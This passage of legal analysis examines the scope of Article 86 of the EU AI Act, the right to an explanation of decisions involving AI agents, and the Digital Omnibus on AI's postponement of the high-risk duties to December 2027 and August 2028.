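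Article 86 excludes critical infrastructure, and it applies to the listed areas rather than to regulated products. It therefore wouldn't cover an agent that controls a water supply, and it probably wouldn't cover one that recommends drug doses as part of a medical device. Where the article does apply, a short list of decisive reasons, such as the minimal sufficient explanation, could form part of the answer. But the affected person is entitled to an explanation of the *organization's* decision, and the agent's component values wouldn't provide one if an employee overrode the agent or followed it for her own reasons.

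These high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026 for the listed areas and August 2027 for regulated products. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, respectively (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). The postponement covers Articles 13 and 14. It is less clear whether it covers Article 86, which is in a different chapter but depends on the same high-risk classification.
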